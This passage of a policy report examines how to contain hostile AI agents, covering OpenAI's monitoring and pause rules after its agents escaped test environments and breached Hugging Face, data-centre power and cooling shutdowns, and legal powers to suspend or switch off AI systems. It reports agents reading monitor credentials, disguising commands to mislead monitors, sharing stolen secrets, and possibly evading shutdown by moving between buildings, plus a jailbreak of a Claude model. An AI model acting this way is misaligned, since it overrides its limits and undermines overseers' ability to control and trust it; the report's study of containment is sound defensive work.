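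OpenAI's handling of these discoveries has drawn criticism. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported one incident that the company had not promptly disclosed. Late disclosure matters for containment because only the owner of an outside site can check it for stolen credentials or leftover accounts. Other AI companies have also reported worrying incidents since the summer (ABC News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026).

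### The two 30-minute rules

OpenAI has responded mainly by watching its agents more closely. Automated monitors now read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with more safeguards, played a smaller part in the attack.

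OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment at once. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive.

If both periods run in full, the agents keep working for an hour. An agent that acts every 20 seconds takes 180 actions in that time, and at Hugging Face, agents went from the first disclosure to sharing live credentials in 26 minutes. Still, if OpenAI had paused the runs within an hour of the July 19 alert, it would have stopped them about 100 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets.

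The pause rule also changes what happens when staff are unsure. After a severe alert, they now need a good reason to let a run continue, whereas previously it continued unless somebody found a good reason to stop it. This might not have helped on June 27, because the responders had correctly explained the scan and thought it acceptable. OpenAI is therefore also writing criteria for which behaviour staff must report and how they should respond. These will cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The June 27 responders had evidence of both.

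OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company has since improved the monitors specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Agents might also mislead a monitor. METR found that the agents had developed a way to make one command look like another in their transcripts, and had used it on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

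The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

### Automatic shutdown

Both 30-minute rules rely on people to respond. In its August report, OpenAI said it was working on a system that would terminate an evaluation if paged staff didn't answer within a short time. It was also building a tool that would let responders halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once, which would have been useful on July 19. The company describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its "end goal". It does not appear to have announced since the report that any of these measures is working.

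Internal evaluations are a sensible place to introduce automatic shutdown. A false alarm wastes some computing time and delays the researchers, but no customer loses service, so OpenAI can set a low threshold for shutting agents down. A cloud provider that used an equally low threshold for its customers' workloads would soon interrupt something important.

The agents might also interfere with the shutdown system. On July 19, they read credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but it now advises companies to assume that models may attack the systems that control them. An automatic shutdown would have to run where the agents can't reach it and use separate credentials. Ma and Forzani put their proposed throttle inside the chip for a similar reason.

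## Cutting power and cooling

Unlike isolation, cutting a machine's power stops every program on it, regardless of which model an agent uses or who controls the software. But data centres have several layers of backup power, which a defender must also shut off. Cutting power to a room also stops the work of every other customer with machines there.

### From the grid to the rack

A large data centre usually takes high-voltage power from the grid through two or more cables, called feeds. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear, a bank of large switches and circuit breakers, sends the current to different parts of the building. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over almost instantly if the grid falters. From there it goes through distribution panels to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers.

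The UPS only has to last until the diesel generators start. The January 2025 *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes several designs. A central UPS typically serves 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment from one bank of batteries. Other sites put a small battery unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. A third design replaces the batteries with a heavy spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a clutch connects a diesel engine. Once the generators are running, the site can continue for as long as it has fuel, often a day or more.

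If an electricity utility disconnects a data centre, the equipment inside usually keeps running on the centre's own backup power. In July 2024, many data centres in Virginia left the grid after a fault on a power line and ran on backup power for hours.

On October 20, 2026, a data centre in London lost power after its grid supply failed, but only because its backup generators also failed to start. According to Google Cloud (2026), which uses the building, one of its two main feeds was open for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other. The controller that starts the generators was measuring voltage on the grid side of the open breaker, so it registered a healthy supply and never sent the start signal. The batteries ran out after about seven minutes.

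To stop the machines on purpose, a defender would have to block the generators as well, or cut the power closer to the racks.

| Where the defender cuts | What happens | How long computing continues |
|---|---|---|
| The grid feeds | The UPS takes over and the generators start | As long as the fuel lasts |
| The grid feeds and the generators | The UPS runs down | Usually minutes |
| The output of a central UPS | The racks lose power | Not at all, unless the racks have their own batteries |
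| The supply to the servers, after every battery | The servers lose power | Not at all |

Even a few minutes on batteries can matter, because an agent that acts every 20 seconds could take 15 more actions in five minutes. Many data centres also send servers a message when they switch to battery power, so that the servers can shut down cleanly. An agent that reads this message has advance warning of the shutdown.

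### Emergency power-off

An emergency power-off (EPO) avoids this delay by cutting the backup supply along with the grid supply. It is usually a large red button near the exit. It began as a fire safety measure. After a 1959 fire in an Air Force office at the Pentagon destroyed three IBM mainframes, the National Fire Protection Association developed rules for computer rooms.

In the United States, the requirement for an EPO comes mainly from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* describes the article as an exchange. Designers may run cables more freely through the space under a raised floor, where the cooling air flows, but this adds to the fire risk. In return, they must provide a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room or in a marked zone of it. They must also provide a way to disconnect the room's own cooling units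 and close the dampers that keep smoke from spreading.

Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* explains that the main purpose of an emergency power off (EPO) control is to protect firefighters from electrocution. They need a fast, simple way to make sure the electrical system is dead. The control was not designed to save data or allow a quick restart.

A defender can use the same button against an agent, and the agent's software can't block it. But each button covers only a room or a zone, so shutting down a model that runs across several halls may require several people at several doors. Many important sites may have no button, because the code exempts "critical operations data systems", which include systems that must run continuously for public safety, national security or business continuity. The operator of almost any commercial data centre could argue that it qualifies, though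 the local inspector has to agree.

To use the exemption, a site needs smoke detection, fire suppression, suitable cables, an approved procedure for removing power, and qualified staff available at all times to instruct emergency responders. The procedure is slower than a button but may suit a defender better, because the staff know which breakers feed which machines and could perhaps leave part of the room running.

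Owners have good reason to avoid emergency power off buttons. According to TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?*, accidental use was historically a major cause of data-centre outages, usually because somebody mistook the button for a door release. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* describes how the code stopped requiring a button at every main exit, to reduce the risk of accidental and malicious use. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off*, a page of instructions for a server room, describes a room that still has a button at each exit, but with a protective cover.

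An emergency power-off (EPO) button can also fail unnoticed if nobody tests it. A network engineer recalled a planned test of an EPO that hadn't been tried for a couple of years. The button did nothing because a fuse in its own circuit had blown.

Fire departments provide the clearest examples of outsiders cutting all power to a commercial data centre. In March 2026, objects struck an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates during Iranian attacks and started a fire. According to an AWS statement in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department shut off both the grid supply and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to restore power. The Express Tribune (2026) adds that the authorities cut power to two clusters of data centres and that AWS expected recovery to take at least a day. In Paris in April 2023, cooling water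 leaked into a UPS room and started a fire, which led to an evacuation and a power shutdown (Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2023)). Anyone at either site could see the danger, but a fire officer asked to shut down a building because of a hostile program would have to rely on someone else's account of the threat.

### Orderly and sudden shutdowns

An emergency power-off (EPO) cuts power immediately, before the operating system can tell programs to finish or write data waiting in memory to disk, as it would in an orderly shutdown.

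| | Orderly shutdown | Sudden power-off |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Minutes, or up to an hour for a large hall | Less than a second |
| Work in progress | Programs can save it | Everything since the last save disappears |
| Evidence in memory | Lost unless investigators copy it first | Lost |
| Evidence on disk | The attacker's clean-up programs may delete it | Mostly intact, but unreadable if the only key was in memory |
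| Hardware | Very little risk | Small risk, mainly that worn parts fail on restart |
| Restart | Usually faster | Hours, largely to check and repair storage |
| Needs the machine's software to cooperate | Yes | No |

The London outage is a good measure of the restart time, because the equipment in the halls was undamaged. The halls were without power for about 80 minutes, and after it returned, Google needed almost five more hours to get 99.5% of the virtual machines running. Storage devices that had stopped in the middle of their work had to recover first, and engineers held back other services to avoid making matters worse. A deliberate EPO in a large cloud data centre would probably also cause several hours of downtime beyond the time the defender kept the power off.

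The loss of work is easier to limit. AI training programs regularly save checkpoints so that they can resume after a failure. If a training run on 10,000 GPUs saves every two hours, a sudden power cut destroys an hour of progress on average, or 10,000 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $30,000, which the owner of a large cluster can easily afford. Losing a database's most recent transactions is more serious, because customers may already have acted on them.

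An orderly shutdown looks better on most of these measures, but it gives a hostile agent time to react. When a hall in the Netherlands overheated in July 2026, Google's engineers took 55 minutes to shut down all the reachable servers and network devices in one service. An agent with a 10-gigabit connection could copy a 400-gigabyte model to another site in just over five minutes. With administrator rights, it could also ignore the instruction to stop.

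Isolating the machines first solves much of this problem, because the agent then can't copy itself out while the defender shuts them down in the proper order. Cutting power suddenly makes the most sense when isolation has failed or the agent is destroying something inside the room.

### What happens when the cooling stops

Almost all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat. If the cooling stops, a rack warms at a rate of

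dT/dt = (P − Q) / (m · c)

where P is the power it draws, Q the heat that any remaining cooling removes, m the mass of the rack, and c its specific heat, the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. Take a densely packed AI rack that draws 120 kilowatts, weighs 1,000 kilograms and has an average specific heat of 500 joules per kilogram per degree. With no cooling at all, it warms by 120,000 / (1,000 × 500) = 0.24 degrees a second, or 30 degrees in about two minutes.

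The chips warm much faster than the rack as a whole, because they produce most of the heat and have little mass. If the coolant stopped carrying heat away, a 1,000-watt chip attached to a one-kilogram copper plate would warm the plate by about 2.6 degrees a second, or 30 degrees in under 12 seconds. Chips automatically slow down when they get too hot, and they switch off if this isn't enough.

Older equipment heats up much more slowly. A rack of the same mass that draws 10 kilowatts would take 25 minutes to warm by 30 degrees, and the air and walls of the room absorb some of the heat. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) gives a detailed timeline of the Dutch case, which began when the grid voltage dropped for three milliseconds.

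| Time after the voltage drop | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The cooling controller drops offline and the water pumps stop |
| 41 minutes | Network switches exceed 60°C |
| 1 hour 8 minutes | Six storage clusters have shut down automatically because of the heat |
| 2 hours 5 minutes | The hall reaches 44°C, above the safe limit for the machines |
| 3 hours 31 minutes | Engineers have shut down every server and network device they can reach |
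| 4 hours 41 minutes | The cooling fully recovers |

A defender who cut the cooling in this hall would have waited an hour or more for much of the equipment to stop. An agent could have used that time, and the temperature sensors would have warned it.

Cutting most of the cooling causes a different problem, because it could badly slow customers with heavy workloads while a lone agent carried on almost as before. Suppose backup units can still remove 48 kilowatts of heat from the 120-kilowatt rack. The chips slow down until the rack draws only 48 kilowatts, and then it stops warming. In the earlier power-cap tests, a chip held to the same 40% of its rated power barely slowed when it generated one answer at a time. The comparison is rough, since heat and a power cap limit a chip in slightly different ways.

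Experienced operators treat loss of cooling as a reason to cut the power. During the record heat of July 2022, several cooling systems failed at once in a London data centre that Google used. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* reports that engineers tried to repair them during the day, then powered down part of the site at 6 p.m. to prevent further damage. By then the cooling had been failing for about three and a half hours, according to the times in Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2022).

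It is hard to find a case where cutting the cooling is better than cutting the power. It is slower, may not stop the agent, and risks damaging other people's machines. It also doesn't preserve evidence, since the chips end up switched off either way.

Cutting the cooling could be a last resort in a liquid-cooled hall if nobody could open the breakers, for example because a tenant had locked the electrical room. Closing a coolant valve might then stop the racks within minutes. But each rack normally has its own breaker or plug as well as its own valve, and anyone who can reach the valve can probably reach the plug.

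### What outages cost other people

No government or company appears to have switched off a commercial data centre to stop an AI-driven cyberattack, so accidental outages are the best available guide to the collateral damage.

The worst recent case began on September 26, 2025, when a battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computer systems for the South Korean government. The fire damaged 96 systems directly, but officials shut down 647 in all, including postal banking and digital identity services. Restoring most of them took weeks. The fire also destroyed a shared drive holding about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no outside backup. The 551 systems that officials switched off without direct fire damage are a better comparison for a deliberate power cut than the shared drive, because a power cut wouldn't burn anything.

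Two months later, a cooling failure stopped trading at CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures markets. CME announced the halt on the evening of Thanksgiving, and Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trace it to a data centre in Aurora, Illinois. The data centre's owner, CyrusOne, blamed staff and contractors who hadn't followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The markets were down for more than ten hours (Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025)).

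A single AWS data centre in northern Virginia overheated on May 7, 2026. AWS's status updates, which Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces, show that servers shut themselves down to protect their hardware and that AWS needed about 21.5 hours to restore normal cooling. Customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase couldn't trade or withdraw money for several hours. ITPro's *The AWS outage explained* also lists CME Group and the gambling company FanDuel among those affected.

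Coinbase's case shows why a building operator can't easily predict the harm from a shutdown. Only one of AWS's six zones in that region had problems, but Coinbase ran the five machines that matched buyers with sellers close together in that zone to make trading fast. InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) explains that a majority of the five had to agree on each trade, and three went down. Engineers had to change code and rebuild the group by hand. AWS could see that Coinbase rented those machines, but it may not have known that the whole exchange would stop without them.

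| Outage | What failed | Duration | Who lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daejeon, September 2025 | Battery fire | Weeks for most systems | Users of 647 government systems |
| Aurora, November 2025 | Cooling | More than 10 hours | Traders in CME's futures and options |
| Virginia, May 2026 | Cooling | About 21.5 hours to restore cooling | Coinbase, FanDuel and other AWS customers |
| Netherlands, July 2026 | Cooling, and power to one row | Nearly 15 hours | Users of three specialised Google services |
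| London, October 2026 | Grid supply and generator control | Just over 6 hours | Customers in one Google zone, and some in others |

The London outage spread beyond the building that lost power. Customers' systems switched at the same time to Google's two other zones in the region and overloaded those zones. Some systems that should have moved automatically didn't, because of problems with the storage they shared. A defender who cuts power to one building may therefore harm others besides its tenants.

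Hospitals are the greatest worry, and many depend on computers that are not usually thought of as critical infrastructure. In June 2026, the Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth, England, declared a critical incident and had to move some appointments and procedures after the cooling failed in its own data centre during a heatwave (ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* (2026)). A hospital that rents its computing from a cloud provider could suffer the same disruption if power or cooling were cut to stop an agent in another customer's account.

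### The effect on the grid

A power grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment. If a large customer suddenly stops using power, the frequency and voltage rise until power stations reduce their output, and large swings can damage equipment.

On July 10, 2024, a faulty lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia caused six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. NERC found that the utility's equipment hadn't disconnected any of them. Many had controls that switched the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and its voltage to 7% above normal, neither of which was dangerous. Operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment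 to lower the voltage.

On July 22, 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand after another line fault in northern Virginia. The loss was much larger than in the earlier case and the largest of its kind in PJM's history. Voltage rose when the first data centres disconnected, and a second group using about 1,100 megawatts then disconnected in response. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

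These figures suggest the grid can tolerate the loss of any single data centre. Cutting off a 100-megawatt site would remove less than 3% of what PJM lost that morning. A one-gigawatt AI campus would be closer to the 2024 event, so its operator should warn the grid operator first and reduce the load over several minutes if the attack allows. Cutting off many large sites in one region at once would be much more dangerous, and nobody has tested it.

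Suddenly disconnecting one data centre can also push neighbouring data centres off the grid and onto backup power. This normally harms nobody, but backup systems sometimes fail, as they did in the Netherlands after a power dip of only three milliseconds.

Turning the power back on also needs care. NERC warns that large sites reconnecting without coordination could upset the balance of supply and demand in the other direction, and it recommends that operating agreements set how fast they may reconnect.

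Regulators acted slowly after 2024 but have moved quickly this year. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) describes a task force set up in August 2024, followed by workshops and reports in 2025. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert on data centres and similar loads that listed essential actions, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary that AWS electrical engineer Shalin Savalia wrote in a personal capacity. Since August 1, Texas has required large loads to stay connected through certain voltage dips. On July 16, six days before the record event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by December 31, 2026. PJM expects the rules on staying connected during dips to follow in 2027.

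These rules don't cover deliberate shutdowns, but they could help a defender plan one. The May alert calls for grid planners to collect data centres' UPS settings and find out how quickly the centres can leave and rejoin the grid. Savalia argues that the next time data centres drop gigawatts of demand in under a minute, they should do so at a grid operator's request and for payment. If utilities and data centres practise such requests, an emergency disconnection would surprise everyone else on the grid less.

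### The argument for a physical switch

IAPS prefers physical controls for drastic steps. Its reasoning depends on the claims that a capable agent may sabotage digital controls, can't reach physical ones, and runs only in the building that loses power.

There is good evidence that agents may interfere with digital controls. OpenAI's agents read credentials for the tool that was monitoring them, but staff stopped them with software, apparently because the agents could not reach the computers running the models. Digital controls are unreliable only when the agent can reach them, so physical switches become more valuable as agents get better at moving between systems.

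An agent may be able to reach the physical controls, because software operates much of a modern building's electrical and cooling equipment. In London, staff tried to move the site to a standby grid supply by remote command, but the faulty controller blocked the order and they had to switch it over themselves. The spare controller didn't help because it was running the same faulty logic. In the Netherlands, staff restarted the cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual. Ordinary faults caused both failures, but an intruder who changed the same settings could have produced similar results. An agent in the building's control system might start the generators after a defender disconnects the grid, or report that a breaker is open when it is closed.

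A button wired directly to a breaker avoids this problem if no software can override it. But somebody has to be there and know when to press it. After the London outage, Google ordered on-site staff to practise the updated emergency procedure twice every shift. An agent that can't control the breaker might still deceive the person at the button, for example by faking a message that the danger has passed.

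Gruetzemacher recommends that emergency circuit breakers for AI systems fail safe, so that tampering with the mechanism causes a disconnection. With this design, the blown fuse in the untested EPO would have been discovered immediately, because the room would have lost power. Owners might object that any broken wire in the mechanism would cause an outage, and that an attacker could shut down the data centre by cutting one.

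The claim that the agent runs only in one building is the weakest of the three. Criminals can spread copies over several providers, and even OpenAI took ten days to shut down the last known checkpoint on its own machines. Cloud software may also move the agent automatically. During the London outage, Google's data-processing service began sending new batch jobs to other zones within about a minute, and customers' clusters started replacement machines there. If an attacker had set up an agent this way, cutting the power would have restarted it in another building. A defender therefore has to take a digital step first, either canceling the job or suspending the account, before cutting the power.

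All three claims are most likely to hold for an AI developer's own test cluster. The developer knows where its models run, can keep the power controls off the network, and has no outside customers using the cluster. A hardwired switch there seems well worth its modest cost. In a shared cloud data centre, the defender usually knows less about where the agent is running, and a power cut does far more harm to other people.

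If copies of the AI are running in many buildings, the remaining physical option is to cut power across a region or a country. Gruetzemacher places the shutdown of a single facility in the mildest of three classes of response, and widespread power cuts in the most severe. Such cuts would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would therefore reserve them for an imminent loss of human control over the future, which no AI-driven cyberattack has come close to causing so far.

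## Who may order each step

A company can disconnect its own machines at any time, and a provider can act against a customer if their contract allows it. Anyone else needs legal authority, usually from a court, a regulator or a minister. Providers already have ample authority for the milder steps, but hardly any laws let officials cut power to a building because of a hostile program.

### Suspension under contract

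AWS's standard customer agreement lets the company suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else, or could be fraudulent. AWS doesn't have to prove this to anyone first. The customer still owes any charges from the suspension period and gets no credit for the lost service.

Under Google Cloud's terms, Google asks a customer who breaks the acceptable-use policy to correct the violation, and may suspend the service if the customer hasn't done so within 24 hours. It can suspend the service immediately if the customer's use could harm other customers or Google's network. It can also do so if it suspects that an outsider has got into the account, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's commercial terms let the company suspend service if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk or that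 a customer is breaking its rules, and require only reasonable efforts to give notice.

If a provider suspends a customer by mistake, the customer bears nearly all the loss. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. AWS excludes lost profits and limits other claims to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Suppose an online shop pays AWS $5,000 a month, takes $100,000 a day, and loses three days of sales to a mistaken suspension. Even if the shop proved that AWS had broken the agreement, it could recover at most $60,000 of the $300,000, and probably much less, because AWS excludes this kind of loss. Large customers can negotiate better terms. The shop's own customers have no contract with AWS.

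Such terms let a provider easily suspend a small customer on thin evidence, so slow responses are rarely due to a lack of legal power. Anthropic spent ten days finding GTG-1002's accounts, but it already had the right to close them. However, a contract binds only its parties, so one cloud company can't suspend an account at another, and no provider has rights over a machine that an attacker has taken over in somebody else's office.

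### Warrants to clean victims' machines

In the United States, the police can remove malware from infected computers without the owners' consent if a judge approves. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a search warrant normally covers only the judge's own district. Since December 2016, the rule has allowed one judge to authorise remote searches in many districts at once if the suspects have hidden where the computers are, or if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts.

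The Justice Department used this power in April 2021, after hackers broke into servers running Microsoft's Exchange email software and left web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. A court in Houston allowed the FBI to remove web shells from hundreds of American servers. Agents copied each one as evidence, then sent it a command to delete itself. They didn't repair the flaw in Exchange or look for other malware, so the owners still had to do both. The FBI tried to notify the owners by email afterwards.

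In a larger operation that ended in January 2025, the FBI deleted PlugX, spying malware used by a China-linked group, from about 4,200 American computers. The FBI needed nine successive warrants over about five months. French police and a French security company had found a way to send commands to infected machines, and PlugX had a built-in command to remove itself. The FBI tested that command to make sure it did nothing else.

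Cleaning up after an AI agent this way would be harder. In both operations, the malware was the same or nearly the same on every machine and deleted itself on command. An agent can write different programs for each victim, and if it is still running, it may react when some of them disappear. The FBI also did not remove the web shells until more than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the attacks. Judges can approve warrants by phone, so the paperwork might take only hours, but investigators must first find the machines and work out how to clean them safely.

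Rule 41 is also of little use when the machines are abroad. The 2016 change let judges authorize searches outside their districts, but not outside the country. If attackers have hidden a computer's location, agents may not learn that it is abroad until they have entered it, and the search may break the other country's law. The FBI therefore cleaned only American computers of PlugX, while the French worked with other governments on the rest. Stopping an attack that runs on machines in ten countries may require ten sets of legal approval, and one of those governments may be protecting the attacker.

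### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

A US government order has already led Anthropic to withdraw an AI model from every customer in the world. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the model: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations doing defensive security work. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to immediately stop giving foreign nationals access to either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everybody. It restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the government agreed on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Axios' *Trump administration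 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers regained access the next day.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that earlier letters blocked sales of advanced chips to China, and that this one was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

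The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. More fundamentally, it is unclear whether letting somebody use a model exports anything. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export if it "releases" the technology. But Fable 5's customers see only its answers, not its parameters or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

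Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay responds that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that computers run, yet the rule on releases to foreigners exempts that version. Rozenshtein also suggests that a particular answer, such as working attack code, might itself be controlled technology, but the order restricted the models as a whole. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

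Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded every legal power that could justify it. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction for the order. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including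 the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't affect, could write the same exploit code.

The order shows that a government can remove access to a closed model within hours, far faster than it could disconnect machines in several countries. Who loses access depends heavily on the law the government uses. Export law sorts people by nationality, which is a poor way to identify attackers. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka notes that Anthropic could have limited the withdrawal if it had collected its users' nationalities, which it avoids doing to protect their privacy. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, argues that the withdrawal hurt the people who defend systems against attack.

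During the suspension, Anthropic trained a narrower remedy, a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Developing it took up to two weeks, and a government that thought the danger serious could reasonably want the model offline in the meantime. That argument is weaker because nobody outside the dispute had confirmed how serious the danger was before every customer lost access.

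### Requests that companies don't refuse

Since June, American officials may not have needed a formal order to restrict access to an AI model. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, it limited access to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model broadly only after the administration approved in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic acts as a threat behind every later request.

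This is in tension with President Trump's executive order of June 2, which set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly completed the scheme's framework in early August but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) says it remains unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

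Informal requests could be useful in an emergency, because a developer may cut off a dangerous user or model without waiting for lawyers. But a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court, and its customers may never learn why they lost access.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has clearer written powers, but they work slowly. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) reports that since August 2, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also ask a provider to take safety measures or have it withdraw a model from the European market. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a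 measure takes effect, but the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases.

These powers apply to companies that supply models. The Commission could use them to make a developer fix weak safeguards, but not to close a criminal's account or disconnect a server. Withdrawing an open-weight model from sale wouldn't delete copies already downloaded. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, conclude that European rules suit human operators and fixed software better than agents that keep acting by themselves. They also warn that Europe depends on American models. European customers lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a decision in Washington that European governments had no part in.

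The first test of the new powers may involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month.

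The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) adds that some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover such tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which may well cover OpenAI's unreleased prototype. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the July attack, is a commercial product, and the Act doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. The break-in at Hugging Face hardly seems like a laboratory test, but nobody had planned a real-world test either, so the Commission may have to argue that the companies' duties to manage risk also cover unreleased models.

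### Powers over buildings

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, comes closest to a legal off-switch for data centres. It requires sites that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect to the grid after 2025 to install equipment that lets the local utility cut their power when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders forced outages because the state is short of electricity.

Officials couldn't use this power against a cyberattack, because it requires an electricity shortage. It also wouldn't stop an agent, because the law assumes that many sites have backup generators and lets ERCOT tell them to switch over, which helps the grid but keeps the computing running. Still, the law shows that a legislature can make owners install remote disconnection equipment before they connect, which is much easier than adding it later.

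British and American politicians have proposed powers aimed at AI itself.

| | Texas Senate Bill 6 | Proposed UK last-resort powers | Proposed US AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The grid operator, through utilities | A government minister | The secretary of homeland security |
| What the order can stop | Grid power to very large sites | A data centre, or AI systems running in it | A large company's AI system, or access to it |
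| When | A severe electricity shortage | AI contributes to a security or operational failure that poses a catastrophic risk | After a serious incident, such as one causing $100 million in damage |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | The government rejected the idea in September | Introduced in July, not law |

The British version began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, with support from several parties. Its text, in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would require the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that a catastrophe was likely, and to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order. The House of Commons hadn't considered the amendment by June 3. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net",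 according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument against keeping a model out of the country, but a weaker one against switching off a British data centre from which an agent is attacking a hospital, since foreign governments can't do that on Britain's behalf.

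On October 19, the government put forward its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

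In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. The bill describes a graduated response, in which the government would consider requiring companies to be able to throttle a model, disable one of its abilities, suspend it or shut it down. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime or risk fines of up to $20 million a day. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

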